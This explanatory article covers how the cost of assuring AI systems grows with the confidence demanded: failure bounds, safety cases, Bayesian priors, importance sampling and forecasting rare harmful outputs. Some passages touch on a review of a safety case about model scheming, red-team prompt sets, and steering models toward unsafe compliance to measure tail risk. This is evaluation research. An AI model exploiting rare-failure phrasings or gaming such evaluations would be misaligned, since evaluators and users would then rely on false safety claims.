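# How the cost of assuring AI systems rises with the confidence demanded

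## What assurance means and what it costs to produce

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system will not fail in a stated way, and also the evidence and argument that work produces. The practice developed in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and railways, where a failure can kill people. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) adopts a similar definition, "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face demands for the same kind of assurance. Producing it takes money, labor and time, and a stronger claim usually takes more of each. How steeply the cost rises affects which claims anyone can afford to support and which companies can afford to make them.

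### One claim and three ways to strengthen it

A developer might claim that an AI assistant gives a dangerous drug dose in fewer than one in a million answers. People ask chatbots about drug doses, and *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 230 everyday questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit, checking the answers against the limits on product labels. In one case GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. The total stayed within the daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but each dose was double the study's single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

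The number in the claim is a failure probability, p: the chance that the system fails in the stated way on one use. For a system that always gives the same answer to the same question, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, in effect writes it as a sum over all possible questions x:

p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the share of real use that question x makes up, and F(x) is 1 if the answer to x is dangerous and 0 if it is not. Language models often vary their answers, in which case F(x) is the chance of a dangerous one. The shares P(x) together form the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use. Because the formula includes this profile, the same assistant can have different failure probabilities for a pharmacist and for someone with a headache and several medicines at home.

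Suppose a hospital reads the claim and asks for more confidence. It might want a lower failure probability, such as one in ten million, which is a stronger claim about the assistant itself.

The hospital might instead accept a failure rate of one in a million but want a higher confidence level. Nobody can directly observe p, the probability of failure. Evaluators infer it from a finite number of test answers, and a lucky run can make a bad system look good. They therefore report a failure bound, a claim that p lies below a given number at a given confidence level. A method with a 95% confidence level gives a true bound at least 95 times in 100, and the hospital could insist on 99. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give an example with both numbers: "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines", where three nines means 99.9%. The two are easy to confuse.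 Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, separated uncertainty about what a system will do from uncertainty in the assessment of it, and thought that their field had long neglected the latter. Much British safety regulation asks for failure rates "as low as reasonably practicable". A study group that included two of the three had proposed a companion principle, "as confident as reasonably practicable", which regulators had not adopted by 2007.

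The hospital might also accept both numbers but want them to rest on fewer untested assumptions. One such assumption is that the test questions match the operational profile, the mix of questions that the hospital's patients would send. In the collection that Kousar and colleagues built, 114 of the 230 questions propose a dose that the rules forbid. That mix suits a comparison of models, but there is no reason to expect patients to send the same mix, so a failure rate measured on the collection may not hold in the hospital.

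Another assumption is that the grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer was dangerous, is accurate. Two people labeled the 230 dosing questions independently, using a shared guide, and agreed on 222. That is very good for human judgment, but it leaves disagreement on 3.5% of the questions, and the claim allows only one dangerous answer in a million. A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand would raise about a thousand false alarms over a million answers, which would make the single real failure hard to find. A grader that misses half of the dangerous answers would make the assistant look twice as safe as it is.

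The developer usually supplies the model, the records of use and often the test results, so an outsider has to trust that the tested version is the one on sale and that no unfavorable runs were left out. More testing does not solve these problems. If the test questions are drawn from the wrong profile, adding a million more only tightens the bound around the wrong number.

Bloomfield and colleagues also worked out how doubt and failure probability combine. Let y be the claimed bound and x the doubt that the claim is true. If the claim is true, the chance of failure on the next use is at most y. If it is false, nothing limits the chance of failure, which could in the worst case be 1. The overall chance is therefore at most

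(1 − x) · y + x = x + y − xy

With y at one in a million and x at 5%, the result is about one in twenty. "Doubt" here is a degree of belief, which differs from the confidence level of a statistical method and includes doubt about assumptions as well as bad luck in sampling. The worst case is pessimistic, since few people would expect an assistant that misses its one-in-a-million target to poison everybody. Still, the formula shows why lowering p soon stops helping if the doubt stays the same. In an example from the same paper, an expert needs to be sure of one failure in a thousand and argues for one in ten thousand to leave a margin. The expert must hold that stronger claim with 99.91% confidence.

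### Three kinds of evidence

Statistical evaluation means running a system on many sampled cases to estimate or bound how often it fails. For the dosing assistant, evaluators would draw questions from the operational profile, grade the answers and compute a bound. The values of p and the confidence level determine how many questions they need. But *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI medical advice, points out that reviewing a sample of cases cannot systematically detect the rare but severe failures that matter most.

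Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries. A red team would try misspelled brand names, two products with the same ingredient, or a user who leaves out when the last dose was. It can turn up in an afternoon a failure that random sampling would miss for years, but a list of discovered failures does not reveal how often they occur in use. Zhao illustrates the gap with an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that each came into play roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that strikes every five years prevents 0.2. (Evaluators can turn a biased search into an estimate if they know how much more often they tested each kind of case than users would raise it, and reweight accordingly.)

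Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a system meets a written specification. Such a proof covers every case within its specification and assumptions, including those that no tester thought of. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that a proof leaves open: between the written requirements and what people want, and between the assumed environment and the real one. The paracetamol case shows both. A specification that mentioned only the 4,000 mg daily limit would pass an assistant that approves 2,000 mg twice a day. Even a complete specification would not help a user who has also taken a cold remedy containing paracetamol and does not say so.

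### The safety case, and the confidence hidden inside it

None of these kinds of evidence supports the dosing claim alone, so they have to be combined. Many industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry was the first to introduce safety cases formally, in 1965. A safety case for the assistant would put the one-in-a-million claim at the top and support it with smaller claims, each with its own evidence. These might be, for instance, that the test questions match real use, that the grader catches dangerous answers, that a determined red team found no easy way past its safeguards, and that the tested model is the deployed one. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece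 of evidence or the link between them.

Top-level claims in AI safety cases are often yes-or-no statements. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took an example from a published template about cyberattacks: "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Readers can't tell from this sentence how confident its writers are. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a forecast that tomorrow will be sunny. If past forecasts of sun were wrong one time in twenty, the forecasting is 95% reliable, but the forecast itself doesn't include that figure. The yes-or-no form therefore hides a developer's choice between claiming that the system poses no risk at all, with modest confidence in the argument, and claiming that the chance of harm above some amount is below some percentage, with more confidence.

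They then tried to put numbers on a small piece of the argument, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. The claim needs monitoring to notice the attack within one day, the developer to revise the safety case within five, and a shutdown within one more. Each step rests on evidence and on a side condition (that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency, for example), and one further condition says that the steps follow each other without delay. That makes seven parts. If all must hold and they are independent, their probabilities multiply, and overall confidence of 95% requires

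q⁷ = 0.95, so q ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3% in every part. Seven parts at 95% each would give only 70%. A complete safety case has many more than seven, and most of these probabilities would be expert judgments about events that have not happened yet.

The 99.3% figure needs a correction. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend for general use either of the formulas they proposed, the multiplication or the more cautious version that adds up the doubts. Both formulas lower confidence as an argument grows, whatever the reason for the growth, so a more thorough case can score worse than a careless one. Confidence should rise when two different methods address the same worry, and their new method allows this. The 99.3% figure therefore applies to one form of argument, in which every part is indispensable and no part backs up another.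 Many practitioners distrust such numbers. In interviews with 19 of them that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 took a negative view of quantitative methods and one took a positive view. Even so, a yes-or-no claim carries some level of confidence whether or not anybody writes it down, and a system that can do more harm needs a higher level.

### What the work consumes

Compute is the easiest resource to count. Every test answer uses some, and outside evaluators mostly pay for it through API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's AI models. Kousar and colleagues gathered 36,800 answers across eight models and four sets of instructions, or 1,150 for each combination. Expert labor goes into writing tests, grading answers, attacking the system, constructing proofs and finding flaws in arguments. Krentsel and colleagues treat assurance as a problem of allocating human judgment, AI agents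 and compute to reach a required level at the least cost and in the least time. They expect the two main bottlenecks to be human judgment and realistic testing.

Calendar time is a separate resource from labor, because adding reviewers does not always shorten a review proportionally. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) gives a rare record of both. The safety case argued that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six people worked on the review about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all.

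That team also lacked access to confidential information, which no amount of extra work could have supplied. It had no description of the exact system and none of the usual engineering documents on hazards. It could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers wanted outside scrutiny because developers who write their own safety cases have conflicted incentives and tend to confirm what they already believe, but the developer holds most of the information an outsider needs. Providing access takes staff time on both sides and risks leaks, and proposals for outside audits such as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserve continuous access for the upper AI Assurance Levels. Finally, a company that holds a product back for testing loses the revenue it would have earned in that time. This loss does not appear on any evaluator's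 invoice, and for a successful product it could exceed all the other expenses.

All of these are costs of showing that a system is safe, which are separate from the costs of making it safe. If the developer retrains the assistant to refuse doubtful questions, or routes every dose through a calculator, p falls. Putting another hundred thousand questions to the unchanged assistant only improves the evaluators' knowledge of p. Bloomfield and colleagues noted in 2007 that much analysis and verification likewise raises confidence without changing the system.

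Assurance and development overlap somewhat. A red team's discovery usually leads to a repair, and the repair can invalidate earlier evidence because it came from tests of the old version. A workable rule is to count the search and the retest as assurance and the repair as development. Feakins and colleagues would object to too sharp a division. They criticize AI safety cases for arguing mainly at the point of deployment, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. On that view, some of the best evidence comes from records of careful development, and its cost is hard to separate from the cost of development.

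### Cost curves

A cost curve plots the cost of assurance on the vertical axis against the acceptable failure probability on the horizontal axis, with stricter demands further to the right. If each tenfold reduction in that probability multiplies the cost by ten, a claim of one in a million costs a thousand times as much as a claim of one in a thousand. If each reduction adds the same fixed amount, the stronger claim costs at most twice as much. The curve could also start high and stay almost flat, as it might for a proof that is expensive to construct but covers every case. Or it could turn vertical at a point beyond which no budget is enough for a stronger claim.

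There is no reason to expect statistical evaluation, red-teaming and formal verification to have cost curves of the same shape, and no reference work describes those curves. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, complains that software engineering still lacks a systematic comparison of its assurance techniques, and calls for a "field guide" to each technique's cost, required skill, coverage and rigor. Confidence is also hard to plot on a single axis. Cost can, at least in principle, vary smoothly with failure probability and confidence level because both are numbers, but assumptions have no such scale. An evaluator either has the real usage logs or does not, so replacing a guess with a fact makes the cost jump, by an amount that depends largely on what the developer is willing to hand over.

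## The statistical theory of how many tests are needed

For statistical evaluation, a short calculation gives the shape of the cost curve. Suppose the dosing assistant gives a dangerous answer to exactly one question in a million. Its chance of answering one randomly drawn question safely is 1 − p, and its chance of answering n independent questions safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who sees n safe answers wants to rule out the possibility that the assistant is this bad and was merely lucky. If luck of that kind has a probability of at most α, the evaluator can claim a failure probability below p with confidence 1 − α. (A worse assistant would need even more luck, so the borderline case is the one that matters.) The condition is

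(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − p). For small p, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so

n ≈ ln(1/α) / p

At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, so n tests without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows how many tests a system must pass, without a failure, to support each claim.

| Acceptable failure probability | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
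|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 6.9 billion |

Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the number of tests by about 2.3. Lowering the bound on the failure probability a thousandfold multiplies it by a thousand, because the formula uses p itself but only the logarithm of α. An evaluator who can afford twice as many tests can either halve the bound or keep it and raise the confidence from 95% to 99.75%. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra tests, but it protects only against bad luck in sampling, not against a wrong operational profile.

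Public test collections for language models are too small even for the first row. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to several sets of harmful prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 520 prompts puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful output. For 2,100 prompts, the largest set in the review, the bound is 0.14%.

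The price of a test depends on who or what grades the answer. A test might cost one cent if the answer is short and graded automatically, or ten dollars if a pharmacist spends a few minutes grading it. In each cell below, the first figure is the cost at one cent a test and the second is the cost at ten dollars.

| Acceptable failure probability | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
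|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | $30 or $30,000 | $46 or $46,000 | $69 or $69,000 |
| One in a million | $30,000 or $30 million | $46,000 or $46 million | $69,000 or $69 million |
| One in a billion | $30 million or $30 billion | $46 million or $46 billion | $69 million or $69 billion |

Using a program instead of the pharmacist to check for failures saves as much money as allowing a failure rate a thousand times higher. A small company could then afford to test for a failure rate below one in a million, provided that the program's errors are rarer than the failures it looks for.

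### When a test fails

A perfect score is a lot to ask, even of a system that deserves to pass. With 3/p tests, an assistant whose true failure probability is a tenth of the claimed bound has a 74% chance of a perfect score. At a third of the bound, the chance is 37%. Evaluators can make the test more forgiving by allowing k failures, in which case the borderline system must have a probability of at most α of failing k times or fewer:

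Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ α, summed over j from 0 to k

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure probability is below p takes about 4.7/p tests if one failure is allowed and 6.3/p if two are allowed. For a failure probability of one in a million, that is 4.7 million or 6.3 million tests, compared with 3.0 million if no failures are allowed. In return, an assistant whose true failure probability is a tenth of the permitted level passes 92% of the time with one failure allowed and 97% with two.

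Evaluators have to choose how many failures to allow before they start testing. Suppose they plan to allow none, see one failure in three million tests, and continue to 4.7 million in the hope of seeing no more. This gives a borderline system two chances to pass, and it will pass 7.6% of the time, so the real confidence level is about 92%.

After a failure, most developers would repair the fault and restart the count. Littlewood and Wright argued that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing, because a repair can miss the fault or add a new one. Salako and Muhammad (2025) recall this argument in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

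### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Civil aviation allows about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and two papers from 1993 explain why no test program can demonstrate that figure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Testing one computer until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure. One failure is also too little data to distinguish good systems from bad ones reliably. To reject a good system at most 5% of the time and accept one ten times worse at most 1% of the time, testers would need to observe three failures, which would take 342 years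 with 10,000 computers.

The two NASA researchers then examined the available shortcuts. One is to find and repair faults, watch the failure rate fall, and extrapolate the trend. For one experimental program, the fitted trend reached the required rate only after 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain take the longest to find.

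Redundancy would make very low failure rates easier to demonstrate if redundant components failed independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and a vote decides the output. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers also cannot establish independence at the required level, because they would have to observe joint failures about as rare as the system failures they wanted to rule out. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a later theorem that if component failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the components of a fully redundant system yields no better bound than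 testing the whole system as a black box.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. A system that receives ten inputs a second must be extraordinarily reliable on each input to last ten hours, but one that receives a single input a month needs a failure probability of only about one in 14 million per input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They set the exception aside because flight computers cannot run on such infrequent inputs. They also assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant computer. Neither restriction applies to a chatbot, since the requirement is usually per answer and evaluators can run thousands of copies at once. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a billion would still take three billion graded answers, but the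 obstacle would be money rather than time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked a slightly different question: after a period without failures, what is the chance of another? They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence arrives. For an assessor with no relevant knowledge they chose a flat prior, which treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, this belief becomes the density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving t more hours at a given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging over all the rates gives

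∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of running another t hours without failure is one half when t equals t₀. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give a 50% chance of getting through the next thousand without failure, and raising that chance to 99% would take 99,000 failure-free hours.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that a flat prior is unrealistic, because assessors usually know something about how a system was built. They therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterward that the system had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In the most favorable case they worked out, the assessor already had to give it a 46% chance before the test, so the test added only four percentage points. They attributed this to a shortage of evidence, which better statistics could not fix.

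### Starting from the belief that there are no faults

The strong belief has to come from somewhere other than testing, and in traditional engineering it comes from scrutiny of requirements, designs and code. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, sets out the argument. Let f be the probability that the software has no faults at all, and q the chance that it fails on any one use if it does have one. The probability of surviving n uses is then

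f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first stays constant. If f is 0.95, the chance of surviving any number of uses is at least 95%. Confidence that a system is fault-free therefore lets a claim cover more uses without requiring more tests, while confidence only that failures are rare does not.

Tests still have a part to play, in case the software is faulty after all. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that with 95% confidence in fault-freeness, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. A worst-case formula due to Strigini and Povyakalo, which Salako and Muhammad describe, shows how likely. Let s be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the testing. The chance of surviving ten times as much again is

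(0.95 + 0.05 · s¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05 · s)

Nobody knows s, so a cautious assessor takes the value that makes the result smallest, about 0.78, which gives 96.4%. With a flat prior the chance would be one in eleven, or 9%.

However, 95 of those 96.4 percentage points came from the prior, not from testing. To raise the guarantee to 99% with the same prior, testing would have to last about 1.4 times as long as the period the guarantee covers. With a flat prior, it would have to last 99 times as long, but the shorter test is justified only if the 95% prior is.

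The figure is hard to justify. If a development method has produced n fault-free systems out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next system will also be fault-free at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95% takes 18 successes in a row, and because fault-freeness can't be observed directly, each system needs its own long operating record to count as a success. Rushby sees a further problem with machine learning. Assessors become confident that a system has no faults by checking it against explicit requirements through a visible design, but a trained network has neither, only its training data.

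Even with a strong prior, flight tests before certification provide too little evidence for an airliner. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) estimates that an aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its life, while those tests might supply a thousand. The proposed remedy is bootstrapping, in which regulators first require confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying, and then use that experience as evidence for the next six. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, 10,000 hours of testing support the first 100,000 hours of service. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. He accepts bootstrapping when a justified prior supports it, but not when it relies only on tests and accumulating experience. On Rushby's account of machine learning, AI systems would usually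 lack such a prior.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can honestly state a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Zhao and others, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then finds the least favorable prior consistent with them.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give a formula that also fits the dosing assistant. Suppose its assessor is 90% confident, before testing, that the failure probability is at most one in ten million, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below one in a million. The least favorable prior puts the 90% exactly at one in ten million, as bad as the stated belief allows. It puts the remaining 10% just above one in a million, where a system fails the claim but is hardest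 to expose. The odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each safe answer multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), where ε is one in ten million and p one in a million, so

n ≈ ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 830,000

The rule of three requires 3.0 million tests, though the comparison is a little loose because the 95% here is a degree of belief. If the assessor is only 10% confident beforehand, the same claim takes 5.7 million tests. In Zhao and colleagues' example of driverless cars, the strong prior cuts the requirement from 275 million fatality-free miles to 69 million. But no number of safe answers will support a bound below one in ten million, because the assessor has said nothing about failure probabilities below that.

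Ordinary priors can contain favorable assumptions that are easy to miss. Salako and Muhammad set a target of a 99% chance that the next 46 uses would all succeed. Under a uniform prior, which spreads belief about the failure probability evenly between 0 and 1, meeting this target requires 4,602 uses without failure. They then kept only the probabilities this prior gives to a failure probability below one in a million and below one in 10,000, and assumed the least favorable prior consistent with them. The requirement rose to 46,861. The uniform prior's total was lower mostly because of details of its shape that nobody had argued for. A single failure raises the two totals to 9,229 and 52,320. Under some sets of beliefs, after one failure no number of later successes can meet the target.

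### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling changes the tests and leaves the beliefs alone. Evaluators include dangerous cases more often than users would raise them, and then correct for it by giving each result a weight

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

where P(x) is the share of case x in real use and Q(x) its share in the tests. Suppose that questions about combined medicines make up 1% of what people ask the dosing assistant, and evaluators make them half of a 100,000-question test. If 50 of those 50,000 questions draw a dangerous answer, the failure rate within the group is one in a thousand, which contributes one in 100,000 to the overall rate. Ordinary sampling would have found about one such failure in the whole test, far too few for a precise estimate.

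The other half of the test, the 50,000 ordinary questions, limits what the evaluators can claim. If none of these questions draws a dangerous answer, the rule of three bounds their failure rate at six in 100,000. Since such questions make up 99% of real use, they could still add almost six times as much to the overall failure rate as the risky group does. Targeting known dangers measures them precisely but leaves other inputs no better tested than before, and in this case slightly worse.

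Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turned the idea into a method for autonomous machines such as drones. The method first trains a statistical model to predict where failures lie, choosing new simulations near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. It then draws some test cases from the region where the model predicts failures and the rest from normal operation, which keeps any weight from becoming too large, and computes an upper bound on the failure probability from the weighted results. In a simulation of a small drone required to stay within a band of heights, the true failure probability was about 0.0137. With a million samples, the method gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for ordinary sampling.

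The gain is modest, and a failure probability of more than 1% is not very rare. Even if none of N samples fails, the method's formula cannot give a bound below about 8.6/N at 95% confidence, so certifying a failure probability of one in a million would take at least 8.6 million samples. Under the rule of three, 3.0 million would be enough if none failed. Importance sampling therefore helps most when failures occur and evaluators want to know how often. With this particular certificate, the number of samples needed is still proportional to 1/p.

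Proving that part of the input space is safe can reduce the number of tests even more. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with partial proofs of a program's correctness. If a proof covers everything except a region that makes up a share w of use, testers need only 3w/p tests, all sampled from that region. With a proof that covers all but a thousandth of use, testers can support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion with three million tests rather than three billion.

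One of Dietrich's co-authors works at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. DNV explains in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the guarantee depends on a faithful simulator and the right distribution of operating conditions. Engineers can write down a distribution for a drone's height, speed and tilt. Nobody has a comparable formula for the questions people type into a chatbot, though usage logs could show roughly what share of them falls into each broad category.

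### Where the theory stops

These results are proven, so any doubt about applying them concerns their assumptions. Independence is the easiest assumption to violate by accident. The study of paracetamol and ibuprofen questions collected 1,150 answers for each combination of model and instructions, but from only 230 questions. If none of the answers had been dangerous and all were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.26% on the rate of dangerous answers. But if a model always answers the same question the same way, there are only 230 independent tests, and the bound is 1.3%.

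AI developers' published results have the same weakness. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero failures. An OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed up to 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used as n in the formula. If a developer reports 0% without a denominator, there may still have been some failures, because the figure may have been rounded.

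*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to correlated tests, but the assessor must then also supply beliefs about the correlation. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

The operational profile can also change after the test. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule of three to decide when to stop collecting conversations for customer-service agents. If 150 conversations in a row contain nothing new, they support a bound of 2% on the share of future conversations that will. When the mix of tasks changes, the count restarts at zero. Assessors can carry some evidence over if they have reason to think the new conditions are no harsher than the old, but additional old evidence soon adds little confidence.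 In a driverless-vehicle example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions give 84.4% confidence in the safety target. Adding 1,000 from the old conditions raises this to only 89.9%, where it levels off.

Updating a model raises the same difficulty. In their driverless-car example, Zhao and colleagues calculated how much failure-free operation a new version needs after the old one has met the target. If assessors are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 28% as much as the old version did. If they are 80% sure, it needs about two and a half times as much. The old version needed less, even though it started with no record, because assessors had a strong prior belief that it was safe. For the new version, they have only the weaker belief that it is no worse. A developer that releases a new model every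 few months could spend more on re-establishing a claim than it spent on establishing it.

The formula does not account for adversaries, because the failure probability p is an average over the questions that ordinary users send, whereas an attacker sends whichever question works. Suppose the dosing assistant gives a dangerous answer only to one peculiar phrasing, which makes up one in ten million real questions. The assistant has a 74% chance of passing three million random tests without a failure, and the resulting claim that it fails on less than one in a million questions is true. But someone who discovers the phrasing can make it fail every time. Safety against an attacker depends on how long it takes to find such a phrasing, which random tests do not measure, however many are run.

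## Experiments on the compute cost of measuring rare failures

Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes three million safe answers, which is a lot for an evaluator to collect but a small share of a popular chatbot's traffic. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, three million messages arrive in under two minutes, and a failure that occurs once in a million answers would happen about 2,500 times a day. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to measure rare failures with fewer answers.

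### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

A model that refuses a question about how to make chlorine gas may still answer it once in a million attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the question's elicitation probability. If the failure is a specific phrase, evaluators can calculate the probability without waiting for the model to produce it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so one pass through the phrase gives the probability of the whole phrase.

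Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test will probably not include them. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, extrapolate from the ten highest values in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions and large n

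ln(−ln Q(n)) ≈ c − d · ln n

where c and d are constants that the researchers fit to the ten values. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then shrinks the exponent of Q by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁹ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. It should shrink by another third, to 4, for the worst question in 10,000, and to about 2.7 for the worst in 100,000. A model that answered all 1,000 test questions safely could therefore expect, among 100,000 real ones, a question that draws out the harmful phrase roughly once in 500 attempts.

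To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 questions were used to predict the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the sampled questions instead of those with the highest probabilities.

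The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 answers. Starting from 1,000 questions, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Testing 900 questions instead of 90,000 cuts the compute a hundredfold if one pass per question is enough. But dangerous instructions can be worded in many ways, and a check for one specific sentence misses the others. For open-ended answers, Jones and colleagues generated 100 answers to each question, or 500 when failures were scarce, and counted the harmful ones. At 100 answers each, 900 questions require 90,000 answers, as many as a trial run that asks each of 90,000 questions once. The forecast then saves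 no compute, though it still estimates how often the worst question would draw a harmful answer on repeated attempts, which the trial run does not.

The forecasts also have no confidence level, so they cannot replace a failure bound. The rule of three holds for any distribution of elicitation probabilities, provided the tests are independent draws from real use. A forecast also requires the rest of the tail to follow the pattern of the ten worst questions in a small sample. The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the samples, because checking a forecast for billions of questions would have taken too much compute.

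### Making failures common and correcting for it

Evaluators can also hold a question fixed and apply importance sampling to the answers, drawing them from a copy of the model altered to fail often. They weight each failure by the original model's probability of giving that answer, divided by the copy's.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made unsafe copies of models by steering, or adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it generates text. For comparison, they sampled 10,000 ordinary answers to each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, or 3.1 million per model. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them over 10,000 attempts per request. With steering, 1,000 answers per request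 gave similar estimates for most requests. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling, and it could estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

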